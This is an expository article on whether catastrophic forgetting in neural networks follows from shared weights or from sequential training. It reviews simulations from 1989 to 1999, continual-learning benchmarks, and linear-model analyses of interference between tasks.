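# Is catastrophic forgetting a necessary consequence of shared weights, or a result of how networks are trained?

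## What shared weights are, and what "necessary" would mean

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt, near-total loss of earlier learning that can occur when an artificial neural network trains on something new. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that learned one set of sums and lost them when it learned another. The problem persists in modern networks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain that companies tend to retrain a whole model from scratch periodically, despite the cost, because training it on the new data alone does not work.

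Catastrophic forgetting has two competing explanations. One is that the network stores everything it has learned in a single set of numbers, so new learning has to overwrite old. The other is that training usually presents one thing at a time and does nothing to protect earlier learning. If training is the cause, the same network could keep its earlier learning if it were trained differently, but if the design is the cause, preventing forgetting requires giving up some of the sharing, and perhaps some of its benefits.

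### How a network stores what it learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. An input sets the values of the first units. Every later unit adds up the values that reach it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The values of the last units are the network's output. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) proposed a model of human memory of this kind, which learns by changing its connections.

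Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and α is the step size. The loss covers only the current examples, so earlier ones don't contribute to the step unless someone puts them back into the data.

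A lookup table gives each item its own row, so writing a new row leaves the others unchanged. A network can imitate this by giving each item its own unit, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a local representation. In a distributed representation, many units help represent each item, and each unit helps represent many items. "Shared weights" here means the full version of this, in which a single set of weights takes part in answering every input. This lets a network give sensible answers to new inputs that resemble earlier ones, which a table cannot do. The same overlap also makes stored items interfere with one another. A chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists the ability to handle new inputs among the attractions of the earliest network memories, and interference, especially between related items, among their limitations.

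A model with just two weights can show forgetting. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Task A is to output 1 on the input (1, 1). Gradient descent raises the two weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is correct. The model is then trained on task B, which is to output 0 on the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects this output, so training lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The weights are now (0, 0.5), and the output for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. But the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, and gradient descent reaches them if it trains on the two examples together.

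In sequential training, a network trains on one task until it has learned it, then on the next without the earlier data. Joint training uses a mixture of all the data.

### Measuring the loss

Interference is the change, for better or worse, that learning one thing makes to a network's answers on another. Some interference is to be expected in any network with shared weights. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recall that Hinton and colleagues in 1986 expected it to be mild because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss they saw was so much worse than anything in people, who forget gradually. Many papers now use the word for any drop in performance on old tasks. The strict sense matters here because a slow decline and a collapse need different explanations.

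The usual measure of forgetting is a network's accuracy on a task just after learning it minus its accuracy on the same task at the end of all training. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that learns four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task, so the usual measure gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to subtract the final accuracy from the best earlier one, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because training on the second task evidently improved the network's accuracy on the first, and later training undid that improvement too.

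Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, reverse the sign of the same quantity, average it over tasks and call the result backward transfer. In one experiment, a network learned twenty tasks in sequence, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes through the data per task, its final average accuracy was 0.43 and backward transfer was −0.40. The same network reached 0.89 accuracy when trained on the same data in shuffled order. With a single pass per task, backward transfer was only −0.08, so training longer on each new task caused more forgetting of earlier ones.

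A figure of this kind compares accuracy at two moments, so it cannot distinguish a sudden fall from a slow one. That requires measuring accuracy repeatedly during the new training. The figure also lets gains offset losses. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to most of the standard measures, because a learner may lose information without its score falling, or change its answers for good reason without losing anything. A low score may also mean that the knowledge is still in the weights but no longer reaches the output. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a different prompt can sometimes bring back an ability that seemed lost.

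### Three claims in one question

Whether forgetting is "necessary" depends on what one is willing to change. People who say it is necessary may be making any of three claims.

The weakest is that any finite memory must forget. A store of fixed size that keeps receiving unrelated items will eventually have to drop something, whether it is a lookup table or a network. The learning rule, however, strongly affects whether that loss is abrupt. According to *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, early attractor networks, which recall a stored pattern by settling into it from a partial cue, recalled everything precisely up to a critical number of memories and nothing beyond it. Letting the connections decay over time kept recent memories stable while old ones faded. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* adds that a larger store only postpones the collapse unless the learning rule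 also lets the network forget as it learns. Learning itself does not require forgetting. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of every hypothesis with each observation, adapts without forgetting, although a learner with limited memory and computing time cannot generally carry it out.

A much stronger claim is that any network with shared weights must forget catastrophically, however it is trained. Konduru (2026) argues along these lines in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, but the formal result there concerns whether a model's old behavior can be restored without a saved copy of its weights, not whether new learning must damage that behavior. Because the claim covers every network with shared weights, one clean counterexample would refute it, though what counts as clean is debatable. A network that keeps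 its old abilities by rehearsing stored examples shows that shared weights can retain them, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that shared weights can't do so once the old data are gone.

The last claim is empirical, that networks with shared weights forget catastrophically under ordinary sequential training. This claim can be true even if the universal claim is false, and much of the evidence people cite for the universal claim applies only to this one.

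The question remains open. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) says forgetting may be a "structural consequence" of backpropagation, the standard method of computing the gradient, because backpropagation changes every weight in response to a single overall error. Despite the word "structural", this explanation attributes forgetting to the learning rule rather than to the network's design. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) observe that researchers generally assume that forgetting is intrinsic to current architectures and training methods. They compared networks that produced the same outputs through different internal organization, and found that the better organized ones forgot substantially less under the same further training. Their tests are small, and the advantage depends on the new data suiting the network's existing organization.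 Still, weight sharing alone can't easily explain the difference, since all of the networks share their weights.

### What retention requires

For a network to learn a second task and keep the first, three things have to hold.

For a network to retain both tasks, some setting of its weights must serve both. Tasks that meet this condition are jointly solvable, which is usually tested by training the same network on a mix of data from both. If it learns both this way, lack of capacity (the amount of information its weights can hold) cannot explain why it forgets one when trained on them in sequence. If joint training fails, a suitable setting may still exist that training did not find. For some pairs of tasks, no such setting exists. If task B in the two-weight example had required an output of 0 for the input (1, 1), it would have contradicted task A, and no learner could have satisfied both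 without some further clue.

The learner also needs enough information to find that setting. After task A, the example network has the weights (0.5, 0.5). The learner cannot tell from these weights alone that only their sum matters, because a network that had learned to answer 0.5 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have the same weights. The data from task B don't contain this information either. The learner could get it from a stored example from task A, or from a record of which combinations of weights the old answers depend on.

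The training procedure must then reach the right setting. Plain gradient descent on the new task's loss ignores information about the old task even when it is available, so using that information requires changing either the loss or how the procedure reduces it. The right setting can be hard to reach even when the new data favor it. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand to compute y = |x| so that one weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Training it further on positive inputs alone, with a slightly different target slope, can also change the slope on the negative side to match. If the new slope is too far from the old one, gradient descent breaks the symmetry, even though changing only that one weight would preserve it.

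The universal claim is true only if at least one of these conditions fails for every network with shared weights, every pair of tasks and every form of training. Ordinary sequential training can cause forgetting because the second and third conditions fail, even when the first is easily met.

### Task labels and output layers

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on what the test requires. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) splits a standard set of handwritten digits into five pairs, trains a network on one pair after another and scores it under three sets of rules. In task-incremental learning, the network receives a label that identifies the pair, and each pair has its own output units, so the choice is between, say, 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, there is no label and all pairs share two output units, which stand for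 "first of its pair" and "second of its pair". In class-incremental learning, there is again no label, and the network must choose among all ten digits.

The same paper repeats the experiment with photographs in 100 classes, split into ten groups. The earlier *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) includes a version with ten tasks, each of which scrambles the pixels of all the digits in a different fixed way. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks.

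| Data | Training | Label given, separate outputs | No label, shared outputs | All classes told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in pairs | Sequential | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Digits in pairs | Joint | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Scrambled digits | Sequential | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| Scrambled digits | Joint | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Photographs in groups | Sequential | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Photographs in groups | Joint | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

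On the paired digits, 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it got the last pair right and everything else wrong. The 60.1% fits a network that gets the last pair right and guesses at random on the other four. With labels, accuracy on the earlier pairs must still average about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The hidden layers have the same design in all three cases, but the damage from sequential training ranges from moderate to total, depending on the outputs and the rules of the test. On the scrambled digits, a network with no label and shared outputs loses some accuracy but keeps most of it through ten tasks, so the forgetting is hardly catastrophic.

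The output layer explains part of this. When the network chooses among all ten digits but the current data contain only 2s and 3s, lowering the outputs for 0 and 1 on every image reduces the loss, and there are no images of 0s or 1s on which doing so would increase it. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) splits the class-incremental problem into two factors, the probability that an image belongs to a given task and the probability of each class within that task. A network that could still distinguish 0 from 1 perfectly, but assigned every image to the latest task, would misclassify every 0 and 1.

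The training also leaves out information. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, is never trained to tell 1 from 2. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that this is why preserving old learning helps so little when the network has to tell all ten digits apart. In their tests, penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier digits raised accuracy on that task from 19.9% to 20.6%. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, the same penalty raised accuracy from 84.3% to 99.1%.

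Task labels are sometimes necessary because, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out, the same input may require different answers in two tasks, and then no model can solve both without a label. But labels can also make a test too easy. They let the designer give every task its own network, which prevents forgetting but means the tasks no longer share weights. In the extreme case, Chaudhry and colleagues note, a task has only one class, so its label gives away the answer. Success with labels is therefore evidence about shared weights only to the extent that the tasks shared them.

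### Stability and plasticity

A network can retain everything it has learned if training stops, but then it can't learn anything new. Doing both is hard because of the stability–plasticity dilemma, which Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe as a constraint on both artificial and biological systems. A system must change enough to learn new things without changing so much that it loses what it already learned. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish forgetting from failure to learn, since a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network with the scores reversed.

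Chaudhry and colleagues measure a second failing besides forgetting, which they call intransigence. It is the accuracy that a jointly trained network reaches on the new task, minus the accuracy of the network that learned the tasks in sequence. Methods that reduce forgetting usually increase intransigence, and vice versa. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that either the network's capacity is full or the method is failing to use the capacity it has.

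## Simulations of small networks, 1989 to 1999

McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks could serve as models of human learning. Children learn arithmetic facts gradually, but the networks of the 1980s usually trained on all their examples at once. So McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on one set of sums and then on another, and tested it on the first set while it was learning the second.

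### The addition experiment

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe a network for adding two digits. It had 28 input units, with 12 for each digit and four to mark the operation. It also had 50 hidden units (those between input and output) and 24 output units, with 12 for the tens digit of the answer and 12 for the ones digit. Three neighboring units represented each digit, and consecutive digits shared two units. An answer counted as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right sum than to the pattern for any other sum.

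The first set consisted of the 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once the network had mastered them, it trained on the 17 "twos" facts, the sums of 2 and each digit in either order. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, 30% after two, 20% within five, 1% after ten, and 0% by the fifteenth. At first, accuracy fell sharply even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which the network was still practicing because they belong to both sets.

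When McCloskey and Cohen presented the problems in random order instead, the same network learned the sums of all the digits from 1 to 9, so a single network could solve both sets of problems.

The coding did make this a hard case. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share five of their six active digit units, yet the network must output 6 for the first and 7 for the second. Weight changes that produce the 7 tend to push the answer to 1 + 5 toward 7 as well.

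Hetherington and Seidenberg easily reproduced the result with the same network, assigning each of the two sums shared by the ones and twos facts to only one set. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones facts the network answered correctly, out of 16, fell to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. Networks with 13 or 25 hidden units gave similar results.

McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a study of people memorizing word lists. The network learned a list that paired nonsense syllables with words, then a second list that paired the same syllables with different words. An extra input pattern indicated which list applied. People forget the first list gradually under this procedure, but the network forgot it almost completely and tended to give answers from the second list when tested on it. The network had no trouble learning both lists when trained on them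 together.

### Recognition memory and the suspicion of a basic limit

In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) tested whether encoder networks could recognize items they had been trained on in sequence. These networks learn to reproduce each input at the output, usually through a smaller hidden layer. An item counts as familiar if the output closely matches the input.

The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and a single learning trial on a new item could cause serious forgetting. In larger networks, items learned in groups survived better than items learned one at a time, but still faded badly. Ratcliff also found that more training did not reliably improve a network's ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes reduced it.

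McCloskey and Cohen, like Ratcliff, suspected that the forgetting reflected a basic limit of distributed storage, because they traced it to the same shared weights that let a network generalize. The obvious remedies had also failed. McCloskey and Cohen had varied the number of hidden units and the step size, trained longer on the first list, and frozen some of the weights. Ratcliff had added hidden units, as well as output units to signal whether an item was old or new.

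The suspicion invited comparison with Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, which proved that perceptrons, an early kind of network, could not compute certain functions. In 1989, however, the evidence came only from simulations. McCloskey and Cohen drew more limited conclusions. They expected at least some interference whenever new learning altered weights that old knowledge used, and they had seen catastrophic interference in sequential training but not in joint training.

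### A less rigid schedule

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the training schedule largely caused the forgetting. Arithmetic textbooks keep drilling earlier problems as they introduce new material. Hetherington and Seidenberg imitated this with overlapping sets of 13 problems in five stages of ten passes each. The first stage contained only ones. The next three added twos, threes and fours in turn while keeping some ones, and the fifth dropped the ones and added fives.

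They then continued training without any of the ones problems. After 35 passes and 2,730 presentations of other problems, the network still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly. In the strictly sequential version, the network had lost most of those answers after five passes.

This result is less impressive than the number of presentations suggests. The network had already learned the twos, threes and fours alongside the ones, so its weights suited all four sets when the ones were dropped from training. Only the fives, a sixth of the later training, were new. The experiment shows that replacing training problems gradually protects old knowledge in this network, but not that the network could have learned a long series of unfamiliar sets. The method also requires the old problems during the transition, although Robins found in 1995 that patterns the network generated itself could partly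 replace them.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also found savings after strictly sequential training. The network relearned the items it had forgotten faster than it learned a comparable new set.

### Kortge's learning rule

Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, kept the sequential schedule and changed how the network learned. Backpropagation changes the weight from unit i to unit j by

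Δwⱼᵢ = α δⱼ aᵢ

where α is the step size, aᵢ is the activation of the sending unit, and δⱼ measures how the receiving unit's input should change to reduce the error. Every active sending unit gets part of the blame for a mistake, including units that many old items also use.

Kortge's rule replaces aᵢ with a measure of how novel that activation is. For an input unit, novelty is the input value minus the value the network reproduces at the output. Suppose two input units both have the value 0.5, and the network reproduces the first as 0.45 and the second as −0.3. Their novelties are 0.05 and 0.8, so the second unit's weight to any given hidden unit changes sixteen times as much as the first unit's. Kortge computed the hidden units' novelties by feeding the input novelties through the first layer of weights.

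The reasoning depends on orthogonal patterns, which are patterns whose element-by-element products add up to zero. In a network with one layer of weights, training on one pattern doesn't change the response to an orthogonal pattern. Real inputs are seldom orthogonal, but their novel parts tend to be nearly orthogonal to what the network already knows well. The error on the new item still falls, but more slowly, because the weights no longer change in the direction that reduces it fastest.

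Kortge tested the novelty rule on an encoder network with 32 inputs, 16 hidden units and 32 outputs. The network learned 15 random patterns one after another, with up to 1,000 steps on each, without returning to earlier ones. It forgot very little with the novelty rule and more with ordinary backpropagation, though much less than Ratcliff's network had.

Kortge attributed this difference to two details of Ratcliff's set-up. Ratcliff's units had activations between 0 and 1 instead of values centered on zero, which makes patterns more alike, and the starting weights were smaller. Larger starting weights tend to push units into the flat part of their response curve, where later training changes them less. With small starting weights, Kortge also reproduced Ratcliff's finding that longer training could impair recognition, but the problem mostly disappeared with larger ones. At least some of the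 apparent limit of distributed storage therefore depended on the network's set-up.

Kortge then tested similar patterns, creating each item in a new list by randomly flipping about a quarter of the elements of a single pattern. Backpropagation now caused substantial forgetting, and making the network four times as wide didn't help. The novelty rule still caused very little forgetting.

Kortge concluded that catastrophic interference is "not inherent in the architecture". The evidence is strong for this task, since a single set of weights learned the items in sequence and kept them without replay. But the rule works only when the network's task is to reproduce its input, because the error then shows which parts of the input are already familiar, whereas an error in a sum doesn't show which digits are familiar. Kortge also noted that the rule seemed to store less than backpropagation when the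 network was small for the task and trained heavily on each pattern.

### French's activation sharpening

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributes catastrophic forgetting to representational overlap, the degree to which different inputs activate the same hidden units. French measures the overlap between two inputs by taking the smaller activation at each hidden unit and averaging these values over all the units. If one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

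Activation sharpening reduces the overlap by concentrating each input's activity in a few hidden units. After an input has activated the hidden layer, the algorithm picks the k most active units and calculates a new target for every unit:

- for the k most active units, new activation = old + s(1 − old)
- for all the others, new activation = old − s × old

Here s is the sharpening factor, which French set to 0.2. With k = 1 and activations of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), the first unit's target rises to 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the others fall to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.4. The algorithm treats the differences, (+0.08, −0.1, −0.08, −0.1), as errors and adjusts the weights between the input and hidden layers to reduce them. It then runs the input through the whole network, applies ordinary backpropagation to the output error, and repeats the cycle.

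If a second input produces the activations (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4), its targets are (0.4, 0.68, 0.4, 0.32). The overlap between the two inputs' activation patterns is 0.45 before sharpening and would be 0.36 if both patterns reached their targets. After many cycles, each input strongly activates only a few units. Backpropagation barely changes the outgoing weights of a unit whose activation is near zero, so learning a new item mainly disturbs old items that strongly activate the same units.

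French trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, then on a single new one. When tested on one of the original eleven, the network did very badly, so French compared results by the number of training cycles needed to relearn that association. The table gives averages over twenty runs, each limited to 500 cycles.

| Hidden units sharpened | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
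|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to relearn | 330 | 81 | 53 | 175 | 326 | 346 |

Sharpening two units cut relearning time by more than four-fifths. Relearning time measures how easily the network recovered old items, so this result is weaker evidence than Kortge's, in which the network retained old items without relearning.

French tentatively suggested that the best number of units is the smallest k for which there are more possible combinations of k units than inputs to store. The best number here, two, fits that rule. The network had twelve associations to store, and its eight hidden units give only eight choices of one unit but 28 choices of two.

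In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a later workshop, French says that sharpening was ineffective on large data sets because it left too few distinct hidden patterns. French's next method reduced the overlap between hidden patterns without making them sparse. It used a second network to keep the patterns well separated, and this also reduced forgetting significantly.

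### The price of sparse coding

French expected sharpening to harm generalization, because a network responds best to new inputs when many units contribute to the answer. Kortge described interference and generalization as two aspects of the same effect, in which learning one pattern changes the response to another. Some later simulations found this tradeoff in domains whose items combine a limited set of parts. Networks with sparse hidden layers forgot less, but they generalized less well to new items and were worse at discriminating between items.

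How much reducing overlap harms generalization may depend on the method. At the workshop, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which sharpening reduced forgetting without harming generalization. Generalization suffered in models that restricted each hidden unit to a narrow range of inputs. If Lewandowsky was right, a network with shared weights can have less overlap without losing the benefit of sharing, and French's trade-off is not a strict law.

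Too much generalization causes a different problem, which Sharkey and Sharkey called catastrophic remembering in 1995. They pointed out that an encoder network trained on enough patterns may learn to copy any input to its output. It then reproduces every old item perfectly, but it also reproduces new items, so its output no longer distinguishes old from new.

### Networks that already know the domain

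The networks in these experiments started from random weights and learned largely arbitrary material, whereas people bring prior knowledge to a new task, and new facts often resemble old ones. *Virtual memories and Massive Generalization in Connectionist Combinatorial Learning*, by Brousse and Smolensky (1989), tested whether these differences affect forgetting, using strings of letters because they are built from reusable parts.

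They trained an encoder network on 50 random six-letter strings. Afterwards, by their estimate, it could correctly reproduce about 10,000 strings it had never seen. They then looked for strings the network got wrong at first but could learn within five presentations without making an error on any of the original 50. They estimated there were about 2.8 million of these "virtual memories".

The familiar structure clearly helped. In a similar test, virtual memories were roughly ten times as common among four-letter strings as among random patterns of ones and zeros. But 2.8 million is less than 1% of the about 309 million possible six-letter strings. The true share may be higher, because Brousse and Smolensky stopped after five presentations. Their definition also concerns one new string at a time, so the result does not show that a network could learn thousands in succession.

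McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks first trained on a large random sample of items from the same structured domain. They did not have to impose sparse coding or change the learning rule. Hetherington's explanation, as summarized in French's workshop report, is that prior knowledge leads a network to represent new items with less overlap than an untrained network would, so learning one does less damage to the others. In a much later study of far larger networks, *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Dyer and Lewkowycz (2022) also found that pretrained models resist forgetting significantly better than models that start from random weights.

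However, pretraining is itself a form of joint training, and it has to cover the domain of the new task. The early results therefore do not show what happens when a network must learn something unlike anything it was trained on.

### Distributed memories that decline gradually

Two models of human memory from the early 1980s, CHARM and TODAM, store everything in one place and still forget gradually. Both represent an item as a long list of numbers. To store a pair of items, the model combines their lists using an operation called convolution and adds the result to a single running total that holds every pair. Combining a cue with this total using the reverse operation, correlation, produces a noisy copy of the cue's partner.

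Each new pair adds some noise to the recall of all the others, so performance declines steadily as the memory fills. Sparse Distributed Memory, which stores each item in a small fraction of its locations, also declines gradually until it nears its capacity. Backpropagation instead keeps changing the weights until the new answer is right, regardless of the effect on old answers.

These models show that distributed storage alone need not lead to collapse, but they are weaker evidence about networks trained by backpropagation. CHARM and TODAM code items as vectors whose elements average zero, so unrelated items are nearly orthogonal from the start, and neither model learns its own hidden representations. They avoid the difficulty faced by McCloskey and Cohen's network, which had to give different answers to similar inputs such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 5.

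### Small networks and general claims

McCloskey and Cohen's addition network had 2,600 connections and only 32 different facts to learn across its two sets. Its failure to retain the first set proves that ordinary sequential training can cause catastrophic forgetting even when one set of weights could solve all the tasks, but not that every network with shared weights must forget this way. The failure of a few remedies does not rule out others.

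The more hopeful results come from equally small tests. Kortge's main test involved 15 patterns, and French's sharpening worked with 12 associations but not with large data sets. Even so, Kortge's network counts against the claim that shared weights always cause catastrophic forgetting, though it doesn't show how widely such remedies work.

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the same caution to their own work, describing each simulation as a single point in a very large space of possible networks, learning procedures and training schedules. They thought researchers could learn more by building realistic models of particular skills and comparing them in detail with human behavior, or by mathematically analyzing the principles that govern how such networks learn, as Minsky and Papert had done for perceptrons.

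## The mathematics of interference between tasks

A proof can cover every set of tasks of a given kind, whereas a simulation shows only what happened in one network. The strongest proofs so far concern linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. These proofs build on a formula that approximately describes one small training step in any network trained by gradient descent.

### The effect of one training step

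Let f(x) be a network's output for an input x, and let w stand for all its weights. The output gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. Suppose the network trains on another input, x′, whose correct answer is y′, and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw = α (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x′)

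where α is the step size. The output for x then changes by approximately the inner product of ∇f(x) and Δw, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

Δf(x) ≈ α (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The side effect on x is proportional to the error on x′ and to the inner product of the two gradients. In a linear model, the gradient is the input. The two-weight model described earlier learned task A on the input (1, 1) and then task B on (1, 0). The inner product of these two inputs is 1, the same as that of (1, 0) with itself. Each step on task B therefore lowered both outputs equally, and correcting an error of 0.5 on task B caused an error of 0.5 on task A.

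The same term also produces transfer. If the inner product is positive and the answers to x and x′ are both too low, training on x′ raises and improves both, but if the answer to x is already right, raising it makes it wrong. Related examples can therefore help a network while it is learning a task and harm its performance on that task afterwards.

Removing interference everywhere would require the gradients of every two different inputs to be orthogonal, with an inner product of zero. Training on one input would then leave the answers to all others unchanged, however similar they were. The network would be a lookup table with at most p entries, because a model with p weights has room for at most p mutually orthogonal gradients. To first order, Kortge's remark that interference and generalization are two aspects of one effect is true, so a useful remedy has to remove interference selectively.

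### Orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar and colleagues proposed one such remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, in 2020. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) analyze it in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. After each task, the method stores the gradients of the network's outputs on some of that task's examples. During later training, it computes the ordinary update, subtracts the part that lies along the stored gradients, and applies the rest. The applied update is orthogonal to every stored gradient, so to first order it does not change the network's outputs on those examples.

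In the two-weight model, the weights after task A are (0.5, 0.5) and the stored gradient is (1, 1). The gradient for task B is (1, 0). Subtracting its component along (1, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5). Moving against this direction lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, so their sum stays at 1 and task A stays correct. Training stops at (0, 1), which solves both tasks, whereas plain gradient descent stopped at (0, 0.5).

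The model still uses both weights for both inputs and never trains on task A again, so in this small case shared weights and sequential training don't force forgetting. However, the method does store a gradient from task A, which in a linear model is the old input itself, without its answer.

Each independent gradient stored to protect an earlier task removes one direction in which the weights can move. Once the two-weight model has stored gradients for both tasks, no direction remains, and it cannot learn a third task that requires changing the weights. A larger network has more free directions, but each stored gradient has one entry per weight and so takes more memory. Doan and colleagues save memory by storing only the main directions along which a task's gradients vary. This works best when the data have enough structure for a few directions to capture most of the variation.

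Orthogonal gradient descent removes the component of an update along old gradients, whether that component would harm or help earlier tasks. Gradient Episodic Memory (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) changes an update only when it would raise the loss on stored examples, which allows helpful transfer. However, it uses gradients of the loss, which for squared error are the output gradients multiplied by the remaining error. An old example that the network answers almost perfectly therefore has little influence on the direction of the correction. Doan and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since the network can lose the most performance on tasks it has learned well.

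In most networks, output gradients change as the weights change, so stored gradients gradually become outdated. Doan and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks in which the gradients stay constant during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients, so the first-order formula is exact however long training lasts.

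### Two tasks in a linear model

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, asked how bad forgetting can get without any measures to prevent it. Their linear model has more weights than any one task can determine, so each task has infinitely many solutions, and at least one solution, w*, is shared by all the tasks. The model trains on each task until its error on that task is zero, then trains on the next without the old data.

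Under these conditions, gradient descent stops at the solution of the current task that lies nearest to its starting point. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. If wₜ denotes the weights after the t-th task, then

wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*)

where Pₜ deletes the part of the difference that affects the answers to task t and keeps the rest. A projection never makes a vector longer, so no task ever moves the weights farther from w*. Forgetting happens anyway, because the remaining difference can turn toward a direction that matters to an old task.

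Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (0, 0) and whose correct values are (1, 1). Task 1 has the input (1, 0), so its correct answer is 1. Task 2 has the input (cos θ, sin θ), which has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to the first input. Its correct answer is cos θ + sin θ.

Training on task 1 takes the weights to (1, 0). The output for task 2 is then cos θ, which is too low by sin θ. Correcting this adds sin θ times the second input to the weights, which become (1 + sin θ cos θ, sin² θ). The output for task 1 is the first weight, so it is now wrong by sin θ cos θ. This is the first-order formula again, with sin θ as the error on the new task and cos θ as the inner product of the two inputs.

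If the model keeps alternating between the tasks, each further cycle multiplies the error by cos² θ. The table gives the error on task 1 at the end of a cycle, just after training on task 2.

| Angle between inputs | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.130 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.171 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The error is zero at 0°, where the inputs are identical and there is nothing new to learn, and at 90°, where they are orthogonal and the tasks don't interact.

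Evron and colleagues prove the general version. One angle is not enough to compare tasks with several examples, so they use principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any combination of one task's inputs and any combination of the other's. Each later one is the smallest angle between combinations orthogonal to those already chosen. If every principal angle is 0° or 90°, a model that learns the two tasks in sequence forgets nothing, whatever the labels. If any principal angle is between 0° and 90°, some labels cause forgetting, though others may not.

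At 10°, ten cycles reduce the distance to the correct weights only from 1.41 to about 0.75, although the error on task 1 is then 0.13. Smaller angles can make the weights approach (1, 1) arbitrarily slowly, but they also make the error on task 1 small from the beginning. This is why Evron and colleagues could prove an upper bound on forgetting for every pair of jointly solvable tasks, even though no such bound exists for the distance to the joint solution. After n cycles, the worst-case average of the squared errors on the two tasks is approximately 1/(2e(2n − 1)), where e is about 2.718.

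### Long sequences and the order of tasks

Training once on each of many tasks in sequence can cause much more forgetting than alternating between two tasks. Suppose the same two-weight model learns task 1 at 0°, then tasks at 1°, 2°, and so on up to 90°. The weights (1, 1) solve all 91 tasks. After task 1, the model's weights differ from (1, 1) by a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the first input. Each later task turns this vector by 1° and shortens it by a factor of cos 1°, or about 0.99985. After 90 such steps, the vector still has length 0.986 but lies along the first input. The model now outputs 1.986 on task 1 instead of 1, so its error is almost as large as before any training.

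If the model had trained on the 90° task directly after the 0° task, it would have reached (1, 1) and forgotten nothing. The intermediate tasks cause the forgetting, even though each differs only slightly from the one before it.

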